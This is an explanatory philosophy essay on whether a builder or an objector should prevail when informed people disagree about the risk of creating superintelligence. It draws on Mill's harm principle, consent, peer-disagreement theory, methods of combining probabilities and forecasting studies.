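# Whose judgement should prevail when reasonable people disagree about building a powerful AI system

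## The disagreement and what each side could claim

*Superintelligence* usually means an AI system that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet, but some companies are trying to, in the hope that it would cure diseases and lengthen lives. Other people, including some who work at those companies, think that such a system could escape human control and kill everyone. Informed people differ widely about how likely that is, and the decision to build or not will affect billions who took no part in it. When two reasonable people disagree about whether to go ahead, does either have a claim to get their way?

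Suppose Ana runs a laboratory that could build a powerful AI system, and she wants to build it. She puts the chance that it kills everyone at 2%. Ben, who also works on AI, puts the chance at 30% and thinks she should not build it. They agree on everything else. If Ana builds nothing, people now alive will live for another 40 years on average. If she builds the system and all goes well, better medicine raises that to 60 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Ana is the *builder*, the person who wants to create the system, and Ben is the *objector*, the person who thinks nobody should create it, or not yet. At first, assume Ana must either build the system now or never build it.

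The two life expectancies come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Bostrom gets 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. The 60-year figure is a deliberately modest case in which ageing itself remains untreated. In his main case, people live another 1,400 years.

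Ana and Ben have read the same evidence and talked it through, and they still disagree. Theirs is a *reasonable disagreement*, one that remains although both sides are informed, competent and arguing in good faith. Such disagreements are common in medicine, where two good doctors can study the same scan and disagree about whether to operate. If the doctors have similar training and track records, they are also *epistemic peers*, meaning that they are about equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. But a specialist and a family doctor can disagree reasonably too, even though the specialist is better at judging scans. So Ana and Ben may or may not be peers, even though both are reasonable.

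Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, attributes the disagreement mainly to sincere differences in assumptions, and finds it too glib to say that builders want money and objectors want attention. Many people who worry about extinction have given up fortunes to work on safety, and those who do not worry still have a stronger interest in staying alive than in getting rich. One of the differing assumptions concerns how societies cope with dangerous technology. They mostly let people innovate and deal with problems as they turn up. This has worked for most inventions, and Ana expects it to work again. Ben thinks that a superintelligence could gain abilities faster than institutions can adapt, and that nobody would get a second attempt.

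### What exactly they disagree about

Ana and Ben quote different probabilities, so it is natural to think that the probabilities are what divides them. The arithmetic suggests otherwise. On Ana's estimate, building gives people an average of 0.98 × 60 = 58.8 more years. On Ben's, it gives them 0.70 × 60 = 42. Both figures beat the 40 years that people can expect without the system. If *x* is the chance that the system kills everyone, building raises average life expectancy whenever

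(1 − *x*) × 60 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below one third. Bostrom applies the same test with 1,400 years in place of 60, and the limit rises to about 97%. If Ben cared only about the average number of years that living people have left, he would have to support Ana, narrowly, at his own figure of 30%. Since he objects, he must care about something else.

He may expect the same events as she does but disagree about how good or bad they would be. Someone who thinks that life after a success would be twice as good as life now will count each of the 60 years double, and will accept a risk of up to two thirds. Concern for future generations usually lowers the risk a person will accept. On a *person-affecting view*, the only interests that count are those of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On an *impersonal view*, the good of possible future people counts too, so extinction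 is worse than the deaths it involves. For a couple deciding whether to have a child, the happy life the child would lead is itself a reason to have it on the impersonal view, but not on the person-affecting view, because nobody misses out if they decide against it.

Suppose Ben takes the impersonal view and values humanity's future as highly as another 100 years of life for everyone now alive. (The number is invented, and the calculation assumes humanity is safe if Ana does not build.) For him, not building is then worth 140 years per person and building is worth 0.70 × 160 = 112, so he objects. If he accepted Ana's 2% estimate of the risk, building would be worth 156.8 and he would agree with her.

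Ana and Ben may instead disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Part of this is *risk attitude*, which is how much weight a person gives to the worse outcomes of a gamble, beyond their probability. Two people might be offered a choice between £45 for certain and a gamble that pays £100 if a fair coin lands heads, which is worth £50 on average. One may take the gamble and the other the £45, even though they agree about the coin and would get the same use out of the money. Similarly, Ben may think that two extra years on average don't justify a 30% chance that everyone dies now. He may also think that nobody is entitled to expose the whole world to a 2% risk of death, whatever the benefit. He would then still object if Ana convinced him that her 2% estimate was right.

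In September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was asked about a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction by the end of the decade. He said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, but he called even a risk of that size "unacceptable" (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026).

Anyone judging a dispute like Ana and Ben's can try to tell whether they disagree about the probability of harm or about how much risk is acceptable by asking each of them what probability would change their mind. If Ana would stop at 10% and Ben would drop his objection at 5%, better evidence about the danger might help them agree. If Ben would drop it only at one in a million, more research on the probability is unlikely to help much, and it would be more useful for them to discuss what makes a risk acceptable.

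### The dispute in late 2026

Real builders and objectors are about as far apart as Ana and Ben. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", though they also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, had argued in September that the industry should slow down; Altman wrote the same weekend that "pacing" development did not mean stopping it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, wants superintelligence stopped. He can imagine favouring air strikes on data centres that have a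 real chance of producing one, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Some people fit neither camp neatly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November, as a private citizen, that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now because thieves could too easily steal the results.

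The risk estimates run from almost nothing to near certainty. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the company AMI Labs, is not worried "at all" about extinction, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover within a year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and that the fastest possible development would make it "something like a coin flip", as Wilkins (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*. Soares gives better than even odds that humanity does not have another decade. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists 10% to 25% from Amodei, 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. These numbers are not directly comparable, because some people mean extinction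 and others mean a collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, over different or unstated periods. Hinton calls such figures a gut feeling. Estimates of 2% and 30% both fall well within this range.

### Four possible answers

While the disagreement lasts, Ana will either build or not build, so one of the two will get their way at least for a time. A side has *priority* if its judgement should decide the matter during that time, whether or not that judgement is right. If two sisters inherit a house and can sell it only when both agree, the sister who wants to keep it has priority, even if her reasons are poor.

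**The builder may proceed unless someone proves her wrong.** Inventors have this freedom in most of what they do, but Ana has it only if the burden of proof falls on Ben. It plainly would if her choice were *self-regarding*, meaning that its serious effects fall only on her and on others who have freely agreed to them. Two climbers who know the dangers of a rock face need nobody's permission to climb it. Committed objectors to superintelligence also accept this principle. *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let voluntary customers who understand the dangers decide about even "a mad invention". If Ana's choice is not self-regarding, her claim needs other support. She might argue that wrongly stopping a good project does as much harm as wrongly allowing a bad one, or that signs of danger would appear while she could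 still act on them.

Her claim must also hold when other people could build the system. Suppose five neighbours share a garden, and any of them may cut down the old tree in it. Four think the garden would be worse without the tree, but the fifth disagrees and cuts it down. This is an example of the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides, so harmful projects go ahead too often.

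**The objector may block.** On this view, people may refuse a risk they never agreed to, and Ben may refuse it on their behalf, or at least on his own. Exposing people to a chance of harm without their agreement is called *risk imposition*, and every driver does it to pedestrians. If any objection were enough to stop any risk, nobody could drive, so a defender of Ben's veto has to explain what sets Ana's project apart. One possible difference is the size of the danger. Another is that Ana's project carries a *shared risk*, which harms either everyone or no one. Passengers on one plane share the risk of a crash in this way, unlike people driving separate cars. A separate 2% risk of death for each of eight billion people would almost certainly kill about 160 million of them, and humanity would survive. Ana's 2% risk would probably kill nobody, but if the harm did occur, there would be no survivors.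 The defender must also show that Ben, by blocking the project, does no comparable wrong to the people who would have gained 20 years of life from it.

**Neither has priority, and a third party or a procedure must decide.** That might mean a regulator, a vote or an international body. Altman and Brockman lean this way when they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that they do not say who would check that companies obey the limits. This answer requires a body with a better claim to decide than Ana or Ben, either because it represents the people at risk or because it makes fewer mistakes. The body must be able to bind them both. It also needs a rule for the months or years before it decides, because making Ana wait gives Ben what he wants in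 the meantime, while letting her carry on may mean the decision comes too late to matter.

**The better judge prevails.** Passengers leave the landing to the pilot, and perhaps everyone should leave this decision to whichever of the two understands AI better. This requires one of them to be the better judge, since the rule can't decide between epistemic peers. Other people must also be able to tell which one it is without already knowing the true probability. That is feasible for weather forecasters, whose predictions can be checked every day, but much harder for people who forecast an event that can happen only once. Knowing more must also give a person the right to decide. A financial adviser may understand shares far better than a client does, but still may not invest the client's savings against the client's wishes. Even if Ana is the better judge of whether the danger is 2% or 30%, she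 may not be the better judge of how much danger other people should accept.

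## Is the risk the builder's own to take?

Ana would have a strong claim to decide alone if the risk were her own, as a climber's is. The best-known defence of such claims is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that people may use legal force or the pressure of public opinion against an adult's will only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Friends may argue and plead with someone about to do something foolish, but they may not force him to stop.

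This leaves people free to make choices that affect only themselves, or that affect others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". A boxer needs nobody else's permission to fight a willing opponent, even though the opponent may get hurt.

### The unsafe bridge

Mill imagines an official who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back. This does not really infringe his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely dangerous and he may well get across, the official should warn him and then let him go, because only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. He may have a good reason to hurry, such as a sick child on the other side. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who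 are delirious or too agitated to think.

If Ana were alone on the bridge, the decision to cross would be hers. She is a calm adult who has read the evidence, and the danger is uncertain. Ben could tell her that he puts the chance of a collapse at 30%, but if she still wanted to cross, he would have to let her, whichever of them was right about the bridge.

But Ana is more like a bus driver who reaches the bridge with forty passengers asleep in their seats. She may know how much she wants to get across, but she does not know how much each passenger wants to. The fact that she would go into the river with them gives her a reason to be careful and suggests that her view of the bridge is sincere, but it does not entitle her to risk their lives.

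Mill's rule for cases like this is that an act leaves the sphere of liberty and becomes a matter for morality or law once there is "a definite risk of damage" to another person or to the public. He would not punish a man simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. If a man ruins his own health and so does less for others than he might have done, however, Mill thinks society can put up with the loss for the sake of freedom.

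A risk can be definite without the harm being certain, since a drunken policeman may well get through his shift without hurting anyone. So Ana's risk could still be definite even though some experts think there is no danger at all. Even by her own estimate, every living person has a 2% chance of dying because of what she does. A builder who sincerely put the risk at zero would have a better argument. But her estimate would not settle whether other people may question her, just as feeling fit to drive does not settle whether they may question a driver who has been drinking.

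Mill also explains why the public should have a say in some decisions and not in others. A majority that interferes with someone's private life is judging what is good for another person, and it often gets this wrong. People judge better when the conduct affects them too, because they only have to judge their own interests. Most people know little about AI, but they know better than Ana what 20 extra years would be worth to them and how large a chance of dying now they would accept to get them.

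### What consent changes

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg explains why the passengers' consent matters even though they will drown with or without it if the bridge gives way. He separates harming people, which means setting back their interests, from wronging them, which means violating their rights. A boxer whose opponent breaks his jaw in a fair fight has been harmed but not wronged. Feinberg relies on an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a person is not wronged by what they consent to. On his version of the harm principle, a harm counts as a reason for prohibiting something only if it is also a wrong.

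The consent has to be genuine. Feinberg describes a person who agrees to a dangerous proposal while drunk and badly informed, and says other people may step in to prevent it. If the same person agrees again the next morning, sober and informed, the harm principle gives nobody a reason to interfere, and whoever made the proposal will have wronged no one even if the worst happens.

The bridge fits the same pattern because, as Saunders points out in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, a traveller who does not know that the bridge is unsafe has not consented to the risk of falling. Saunders thinks Mill should have dropped the distinction between harm to oneself and harm to others, and said instead that society may interfere only to prevent harm that the victim has not consented to.

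It also matters whether people can change their minds. Mill disliked polygamy, but he would not have interfered with a polygamous community as long as it let dissatisfied members leave. He also thought the law should not enforce a contract by which someone becomes a slave. People often learn more about a danger after they have accepted it, so their agreement means less if they can't withdraw it.

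Whether a risk is the chooser's own to take therefore depends on who would bear the bad outcome, and on whether those people understood the risk, agreed to it freely and had a fair chance to back out. If all three conditions hold for everyone in serious danger, the decision is theirs and outsiders may only advise.

| | Who bears the bad outcome? | Did they agree? | Could they withdraw? | Did they understand? |
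|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operation | The patient | Yes | Until the anaesthetic | Yes, if the surgeon explained the risks |
| A climbing party | The climbers | Yes | Before the climb, and at some points on it | Yes, if they are experienced |
| A drug trial | The volunteers | Yes | Yes, but not from a dose already taken | They know that some effects are unknown |
| A factory near a town | Workers and neighbours | The workers did, the neighbours did not | Only by changing jobs or moving house | Only if the owner tells them |
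| Ana's system | Everyone | Almost nobody did | No | Few people do |

The risks of the operation and the climb are a person's own to take, although a climber's death may also hurt people at home. Mill accepts that a father who can no longer support his children may deserve punishment, but for breaching his duty to them, which would be just as bad if he had lost the money in a prudent investment.

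The drug trial is a closer comparison for Ana, because its purpose is to find out what nobody yet knows. Volunteers can consent knowing that the drug may have undiscovered side effects, so uncertainty about superintelligence would not by itself prevent people from consenting to it. Ana could tell them honestly that she puts the risk at 2% and Ben puts it at 30%, and let them choose. But the organisers of a trial may not enrol people who have not agreed, even if the drug could save thousands of lives. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*).

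The risk from a factory is not the owner's alone to take. Its workers accepted some danger when they took the job, but the neighbours did not, and they can escape it only by selling their homes. The owner can't justify that danger by saying that the land and money are his. Most towns still allow some factories, but they limit smoke, carry out regular inspections and require compensation for damage.

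Ana's system does worse than the factory on every question. Her staff and investors may have agreed to the risk, but almost nobody else has, and young children cannot. Nobody can move out of range. Using today's chatbots does not mean agreeing to a superintelligence, just as renting a flat above a bakery does not mean agreeing to live above a chemical plant.

Suppose instead that the system could harm only a thousand adult volunteers on a sealed island, who had all heard Ben's objections and could leave until the day Ana switched it on. Ana could then go ahead with their agreement, even if the risk were 30%. In the real case, the people at risk have not agreed, so she has no claim to decide alone even if the risk is only 2%.

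### Would people agree if Ana asked them?

Ana may reply that most people would say yes. By her figures, they would gain almost 19 years on average, and many patients would accept a 2% chance of dying in an operation that offered as much.

People sometimes act on a guess about what someone else would want. A doctor operates on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, and Mill's official grabs the traveller. In both cases there is no time to ask and very little doubt about the answer. Ana has time to ask, and she already knows that some people, including Ben, would refuse.

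The builder could also be right about the benefit and still have no right to impose it. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* (2023), an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), illustrates this with a stranger who drugs someone in a dark alley and corrects their eyesight with a laser. The operation could have killed the victim, and even if it succeeds, the stranger has taken away the victim's choice. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery is useful for weighing the possible gain against the danger, but surgery normally requires the consent of the person who may die.

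### Customers, bystanders and everyone else

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are leading opponents of building superintelligence. In *Are you anti-technology?*, they distinguish between gambling with your own life, your customers' lives, bystanders' lives, and the whole human species.

Consent explains most of these differences. A man who jumps off a tower to test a home-made parachute only has to convince himself. If he sells parachutes, he has to tell his customers what could go wrong. If he lands on a pedestrian, he has hurt someone who never agreed to the risk.

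Lack of consent does not explain the difference between endangering bystanders and endangering the species, because neither has agreed to the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares also do not think that a lack of consent always makes a risk unacceptable. They applaud London's decision to industrialise by burning coal, although the smoke gave many people lung cancer, because they think the world was better off in the end. They also support nuclear energy, and trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease. They single out AI because the gamble puts everyone at risk, and they add that the field is immature and the odds are terrible.

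The size of the gamble matters partly because people can recover from smaller losses. If coal smoke is killing people, a city can burn less coal and treat the sick, and other cities can learn from its mistake. None of this is possible if everyone dies, so there is reason to be more careful with Ana's system than with a factory that poses the same risk to each person near it. But this does not show that nobody should ever build such a system. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares also need their claim about the odds, which Ana rejects.

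### Does the test rule out too much?

Almost everything people do affects someone else. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought this defeated Mill's principle. According to Saunders, Stephen said that dividing acts into those that concern oneself and those that concern others was like dividing them into those that happen in time and those that happen in space. If he was right, hardly any choice would be purely the chooser's own, and showing that a particular choice affects others would mean very little.

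Mill agreed that "no person is an entirely isolated being", but he did not think that every effect on others gives them a right to interfere. In his example, people who lose a competitive examination have wasted their effort and may have lost a career. Society gives them no right to be spared that disappointment, and it interferes only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg likewise assumes that, at least in some societies, one can distinguish conduct that mainly affects oneself from conduct that directly affects others. Some cases near that line will be hard to classify, but taking a risk of killing everyone clearly affects others directly.

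Inventions are a more serious difficulty, because there would have been very few of them if inventors had needed the agreement of everyone whose life they changed. Nobody asked the coachmen before building the railways. In 1990 people could live perfectly well without the internet, but by 2023, as the essay on aggression observes, it was hard to find a job, a home or a date without it. The essay admits that the world can't hold a referendum on every invention.

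The test is more reasonable if it applies only to danger, not to every kind of change. The coachmen lost their living because passengers preferred trains, which is close to losing a competition, but a passer-by killed by an exploding boiler was not competing. Ana's system could put accountants out of work, but it might also kill them. If losing work were the worst that could happen to them, her position would be like that of a railway company, and the accountants might deserve help but could not insist that she ask them first.

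### Is building it an act of aggression?

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that people could reasonably object even to a powerful system that did exactly what its makers wanted. Whoever controlled it could spread their own values across the world, whether they were a dictatorship, a company with badly written rules, or a well-meaning person with blind spots. Other people and countries would see this as an attack, and the author thinks they would be right. Some might respond by bombing the data centres.

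To show how much resistance there would be, the author imagines a builder about to switch on such a system. All eight billion people file past, one at a time. Each hears an explanation of what will happen and receives a gun, and the only way to stop the builder is to shoot. The author guesses that the builder would be dead before the hundredth person arrived.

We can learn little about AI from this illustration, even though it seems powerful. Suppose only one person in a hundred would shoot, and these people are scattered randomly through the queue. The chance of surviving the first hundred people is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving the first thousand is about 1 in 23,000. A plan with 99% support would almost certainly fail, and so would many vaccination programmes, because almost no plan, however good, gets through when everyone has a veto.

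In a liberal reply to the essay, a commenter says that the same argument would count against industrialisation. The commenter values a society where people are free to build and sell technology within the law, and thinks it is better to make sure that someone builds a good system than to try to stop everyone from building a bad one. The commenter also worries that countries could use talk of aggression as an excuse to attack any rival that was getting ahead.

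The reply works well against people who treat every powerful invention as an attack, but it does not give Ana a right to decide alone. Free societies already have laws about dangerous activities, and Mill approved of many of them. He called trade "a social act", which society may in principle regulate, and he accepted laws to protect workers in dangerous jobs. Since poisons have innocent uses, he would have let shops sell them, but the law could require a warning label and a record of who bought what, and why. If people used poisons only for murder, he would have banned them. The phrase "within the law" therefore does not settle what the law should be, which is part of what Ana and Ben disagree about.

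Even if no law deals with the danger yet and nobody can prosecute Ana for building the system, that does not show that the risk is hers to take. Mill thought that people whom society cannot hold to account should judge themselves "all the more rigidly", because nobody else will protect those they might hurt.

"Aggression" still seems the wrong word for what Ana is doing. Someone who drives too fast through a village is not attacking the villagers, although he has no right to put them in danger. Ana wants people to live longer, and she may be mistaken about the risk without being hostile to anyone. The word matters because people may use force to defend themselves against an attack, whereas the usual response to a dangerous activity is to regulate it or, if necessary, ban it. "Risk imposition" describes her project more accurately and leaves open whether anyone may stop her, and how.

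### Why the decision does not pass to the objector

Even if Ana can't decide alone, it doesn't follow that Ben should get his way. Suppose Ana lives in a block of flats and wants to remove a wall that might be holding up the floor above. She can't say that it is her own business. Her upstairs neighbour can demand an explanation and ask the other residents to look into it. But that doesn't make the decision his, and other residents may want the wall removed.

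Ben can refuse a risk only on his own behalf. A woman of 30 with a fatal illness might gladly accept his 30% chance of immediate death in exchange for a cure. Ben has no more right to assume that everyone would say no than Ana has to assume that people would say yes. His decision also fails the four questions. If Ana's estimate is right, blocking her deprives billions of people of years of life. They haven't agreed to give up those years, most of them don't know that anyone is making the choice, and in the simple version of the example, where Ana must build now or never, they can't reverse it.

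However, Ana has more to justify than Ben. Mill thought that people should normally answer for the harm they do, and only exceptionally for harm they fail to prevent. Ana might take away the 40 years people already expect, while Ben would leave them with those years. How much more she has to justify depends on when it is acceptable to expose people to a risk without their consent, and on how much they would lose by waiting. Neither point gives Ben a general right to decide for them.

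There may even be good reasons to let Ana go ahead. Mill says that only preventing harm can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. Sometimes people act better when left to their own discretion, and sometimes trying to control them does more harm than it prevents. Ana might argue that regulators understand her system less well than she does, or that a ban would drive the work into secret laboratories. She would then have to persuade other people, because the choice is no longer hers alone. Someone whose conduct affects others must answer, in Mill's words, to "those whose interests are concerned, and, if need be, to society as their protector". Those people include Ben and everyone who disagrees with him.

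## What a reasonable disagreement should do to each side's confidence

Ana has to justify her project to other people, including Ben, and his disagreement may also be a reason for her to doubt her own estimate. If someone whose judgement is as good as hers has studied the same evidence and arrived at 30%, she may have made a mistake. Ben has the same reason to doubt his 30%. Philosophers disagree about how much each of them should revise their estimate.

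### Giving both opinions equal weight

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends who watch a horse race and regard each other as equally good at judging races. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other becomes equally confident that Horse B did. Elga argues that each should now think the other is just as likely to be right. Under this *equal weight view*, a peer's opinion deserves the same weight as your own.

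Suppose instead that the first friend could reasonably stay 70% confident in her own answer whenever they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and her friend about 30 times, so she would conclude that she was a much better judge than her friend. She would have reached that conclusion without learning who won any of the races, just by comparing their answers and assuming that her friend made most of the mistakes.

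Someone who gives equal weight to both sides can sometimes still be confident that the other person is wrong. In an example from David Christensen, another defender of the view, two friends work out their share of the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first can be fairly sure that her friend has made a mistake. Under Elga's version of the view, which allows for this, she should ask how likely she would have thought herself to be right if she had known, before doing the sum, only that they would disagree and that her friend's answer would strike her as absurd. She may not count the disputed reasoning itself in her favour. Ana could therefore discount Ben's estimate if he was ill when he made it, but not because 30% is far above the figure she worked out. She gains little by pointing out that his number seems absurd to her, because hers probably seems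 absurd to him too.

Critics reply that people who followed this advice would have to give up nearly all their opinions about politics and religion, since clever friends disagree about both. Elga answers that such friends are often not peers in his sense. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about whether humans have souls and what rights people have. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these related questions, so neither expects the other to be right about abortion.

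Ana could similarly argue that she need not treat Ben as a peer on the chance of disaster, because she thinks he is wrong about how fast AI will improve and how well governments will cope. But Ben can say the same about her. Elga's answer may allow both to stay confident, but it gives a regulator no reason to listen to one more than the other.

### When the evidence favours one side

Suppose two jurors have heard the same evidence, and one is 80% confident that the accused is guilty while the other is 20% confident. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that this ignores what the evidence supports. If it supports 20%, only the second juror has reasoned well, and it would be strange if both had to move equally far. Kelly thinks what they should believe depends on all their evidence, including the testimony and the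 fact that they disagree. The second juror should become a little less sure of herself, but the first should change his mind much more.

Agreement can mislead people in the same way. If the evidence supports 30% and two people misread it as supporting 70% and 90%, splitting the difference brings them both to 80%. Kelly doubts that this makes 80% reasonable to believe.

But a juror who has reasoned badly usually thinks he has reasoned well. If Ana and Ben both accept Kelly's view, each may conclude that the other should adjust their confidence more. Kelly's view is more useful to someone judging the dispute from outside, who can look at the safety tests and the arguments instead of just averaging Ana's and Ben's opinions of them.

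*Steadfast* views hold that people may sometimes keep their opinion unchanged. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident of something and the other slightly less. Each accepts that the other's figure is reasonable, so it is hard to see why either has to change. A defender of equal weight can reply that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, but that is hard to believe when the figures differ by only a percentage point or two. It is easier to believe that the same evidence cannot support both 2% and 30%.

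The philosopher David Enoch offers another reason to stand firm. People can't treat their own beliefs as just one more piece of evidence, because they have to reason from what they believe. So Ana may take the disagreement as a sign that Ben is less reliable than she thought, while also becoming a little less confident in herself. Justin (2025) replies in *More Hope for Conciliationism* that she is counting the same disagreement twice. If she treats it as Ben's mistake, it gives her no further reason to doubt herself, and if she treats it as possibly her own, she can't also use it to judge him less reliable.

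### Does the equal weight view undermine itself?

Philosophers who are peers disagree about the equal weight view too. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, turns this into an argument against every view on which peers should become less confident when they disagree:

1. Peers who know that they disagree about a claim should suspend belief in it.
2. Philosophers who are peers know that they disagree about step 1.
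3. So they should suspend belief in step 1.

This shows that nobody can reasonably believe the view while the dispute goes on. It does not show that the view is false, and Dixon does not say that it does. Dixon adds that peers will almost certainly dispute any defence of the view too, so the defence will fail in the same way.

*How to disagree about how to disagree* (Elga, 2010) proposes giving ground on most questions but not on the question of how to handle disagreement. This avoids the contradiction, though it can look like special pleading because it exempts the very case that causes it.

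Justin's reply does not need an exception. People can hold a belief with more or less confidence, so meeting a peer who disagrees need not mean suspending belief. Suppose nine philosophers are 80% confident in the equal weight view and a tenth is only 10% confident. If they all move to the average, each ends up at 73% and can go on believing it. This works only if most peers already favour the view. With an even split between firm believers and firm doubters, everyone would end up near 50%.

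Dixon's argument doesn't justify ignoring Ben. Even if Ana suspends belief in the equal weight view, Kelly and Enoch would usually still expect her to become less confident in her estimate. Only the most steadfast views would let her stay at exactly 2%, and peers dispute those views too.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out disagreements like this one. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities, known as a *shared prior*, and update them correctly as they learn things, even if they learn different things. Suppose also that their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Then the two estimates must be equal.

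Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a 10% estimate that the system will cause a disaster. Each privately runs a different safety test, which gives the right answer three times out of four. A warning multiplies the odds of disaster by three, and a clean result divides them by three. Ana's test comes back clean, so she drops to about 4%. Ben's gives a warning, so he rises to 25%. When they tell each other their new estimates, each can work out what the other's test found. The two results cancel out, and both go back to 10%.

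Ana and Ben end up agreeing only because they started with the same prior. If Ana had started at 2% and Ben at 30%, the same two tests would have cancelled out and left them where they started. Aumann assumed a shared prior but did not prove that rational people must have one. Ana might base hers on the history of inventions, most of which turned out well, while Ben might base his on the history of large animals, many of which died out after humans arrived.

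If Ana and Ben still disagree after telling each other everything they know, either they started from different assumptions or at least one of them has reasoned badly. Talking more may expose a mistake in reasoning, but it may not change their starting assumptions.

### Combining 2% and 30%

Even if Ana and Ben give each other equal weight, they still have to choose how to combine their figures. The plain average of 2% and 30% is 16%. Another common method is to take the *geometric mean* of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The odds against disaster are 49 to 1 at 2% and 7 to 3, or about 2.33 to 1, at 30%. Their geometric mean is about 10.7 to 1, which is a probability of disaster of about 8.6%.

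The results differ because the plain average depends on the gap in percentage points, while the geometric mean depends on ratios. Moving Ana's estimate from 2% to 1% barely changes the plain average, but it roughly halves her odds, which noticeably lowers the geometric mean.

The choice between the two combined figures can decide whether Ana should build. If Ben values humanity's future at another 100 years of life per person, as in the earlier example, he should support the project when 160 × (1 − *x*) is more than 140, that is, when the risk *x* is below 12.5%. That limit lies between the two combined figures, so he should support the project only if he uses the lower one.

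| Risk | Average years for people now alive if Ana builds (40 if she does not) | Value of building if the future also counts (140 if she does not) |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, Ana's estimate | 59 | 157 |
| 8.6%, geometric mean of the odds | 55 | 146 |
| 16%, plain average | 50 | 134 |
| 30%, Ben's estimate | 42 | 112 |

There are arguments for both methods. If Ana and Ben think that one of them is right and that each is equally likely to be, the plain average is correct. Half of 2% plus half of 30% is 16%.

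The geometric mean handles new evidence better, because the result is the same whether they update before or after averaging. Suppose they learn something that doubles the odds of disaster. If they update their own estimates and then take the plain average, they get 25%. If they average first and then update, they get nearly 28%. With the geometric mean, they get about 16% in either order. But if even one person puts the risk at zero, the geometric mean is zero, however worried everyone else is.

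Neither method is right in every case, so anyone who quotes a combined estimate should say how they got it.

Agreeing on the size of the risk may not end the dispute. At 16%, Ana wants to go ahead if she counts only people now alive, but Ben, who also counts future people, objects. At 8.6%, both ways of counting favour building, but Ben may still think Ana has no right to impose the risk.

### What happened when people tried to agree

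In 2022 researchers ran a tournament in which specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated the risk from various threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had moved the other much after four months of discussion, even though the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments.

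Some readers suspected that the participants had not talked long enough or had not understood each other. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought 22 people together in April and May 2023 for what it called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain how they chose the two groups. The 11 "sceptics" had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The organisers expected the 11 "concerned" participants to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. They found them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search for safety researchers and others who knew about AI.

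The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views. By the end, both groups could describe the other side's best arguments well.

They still disagreed. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

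| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

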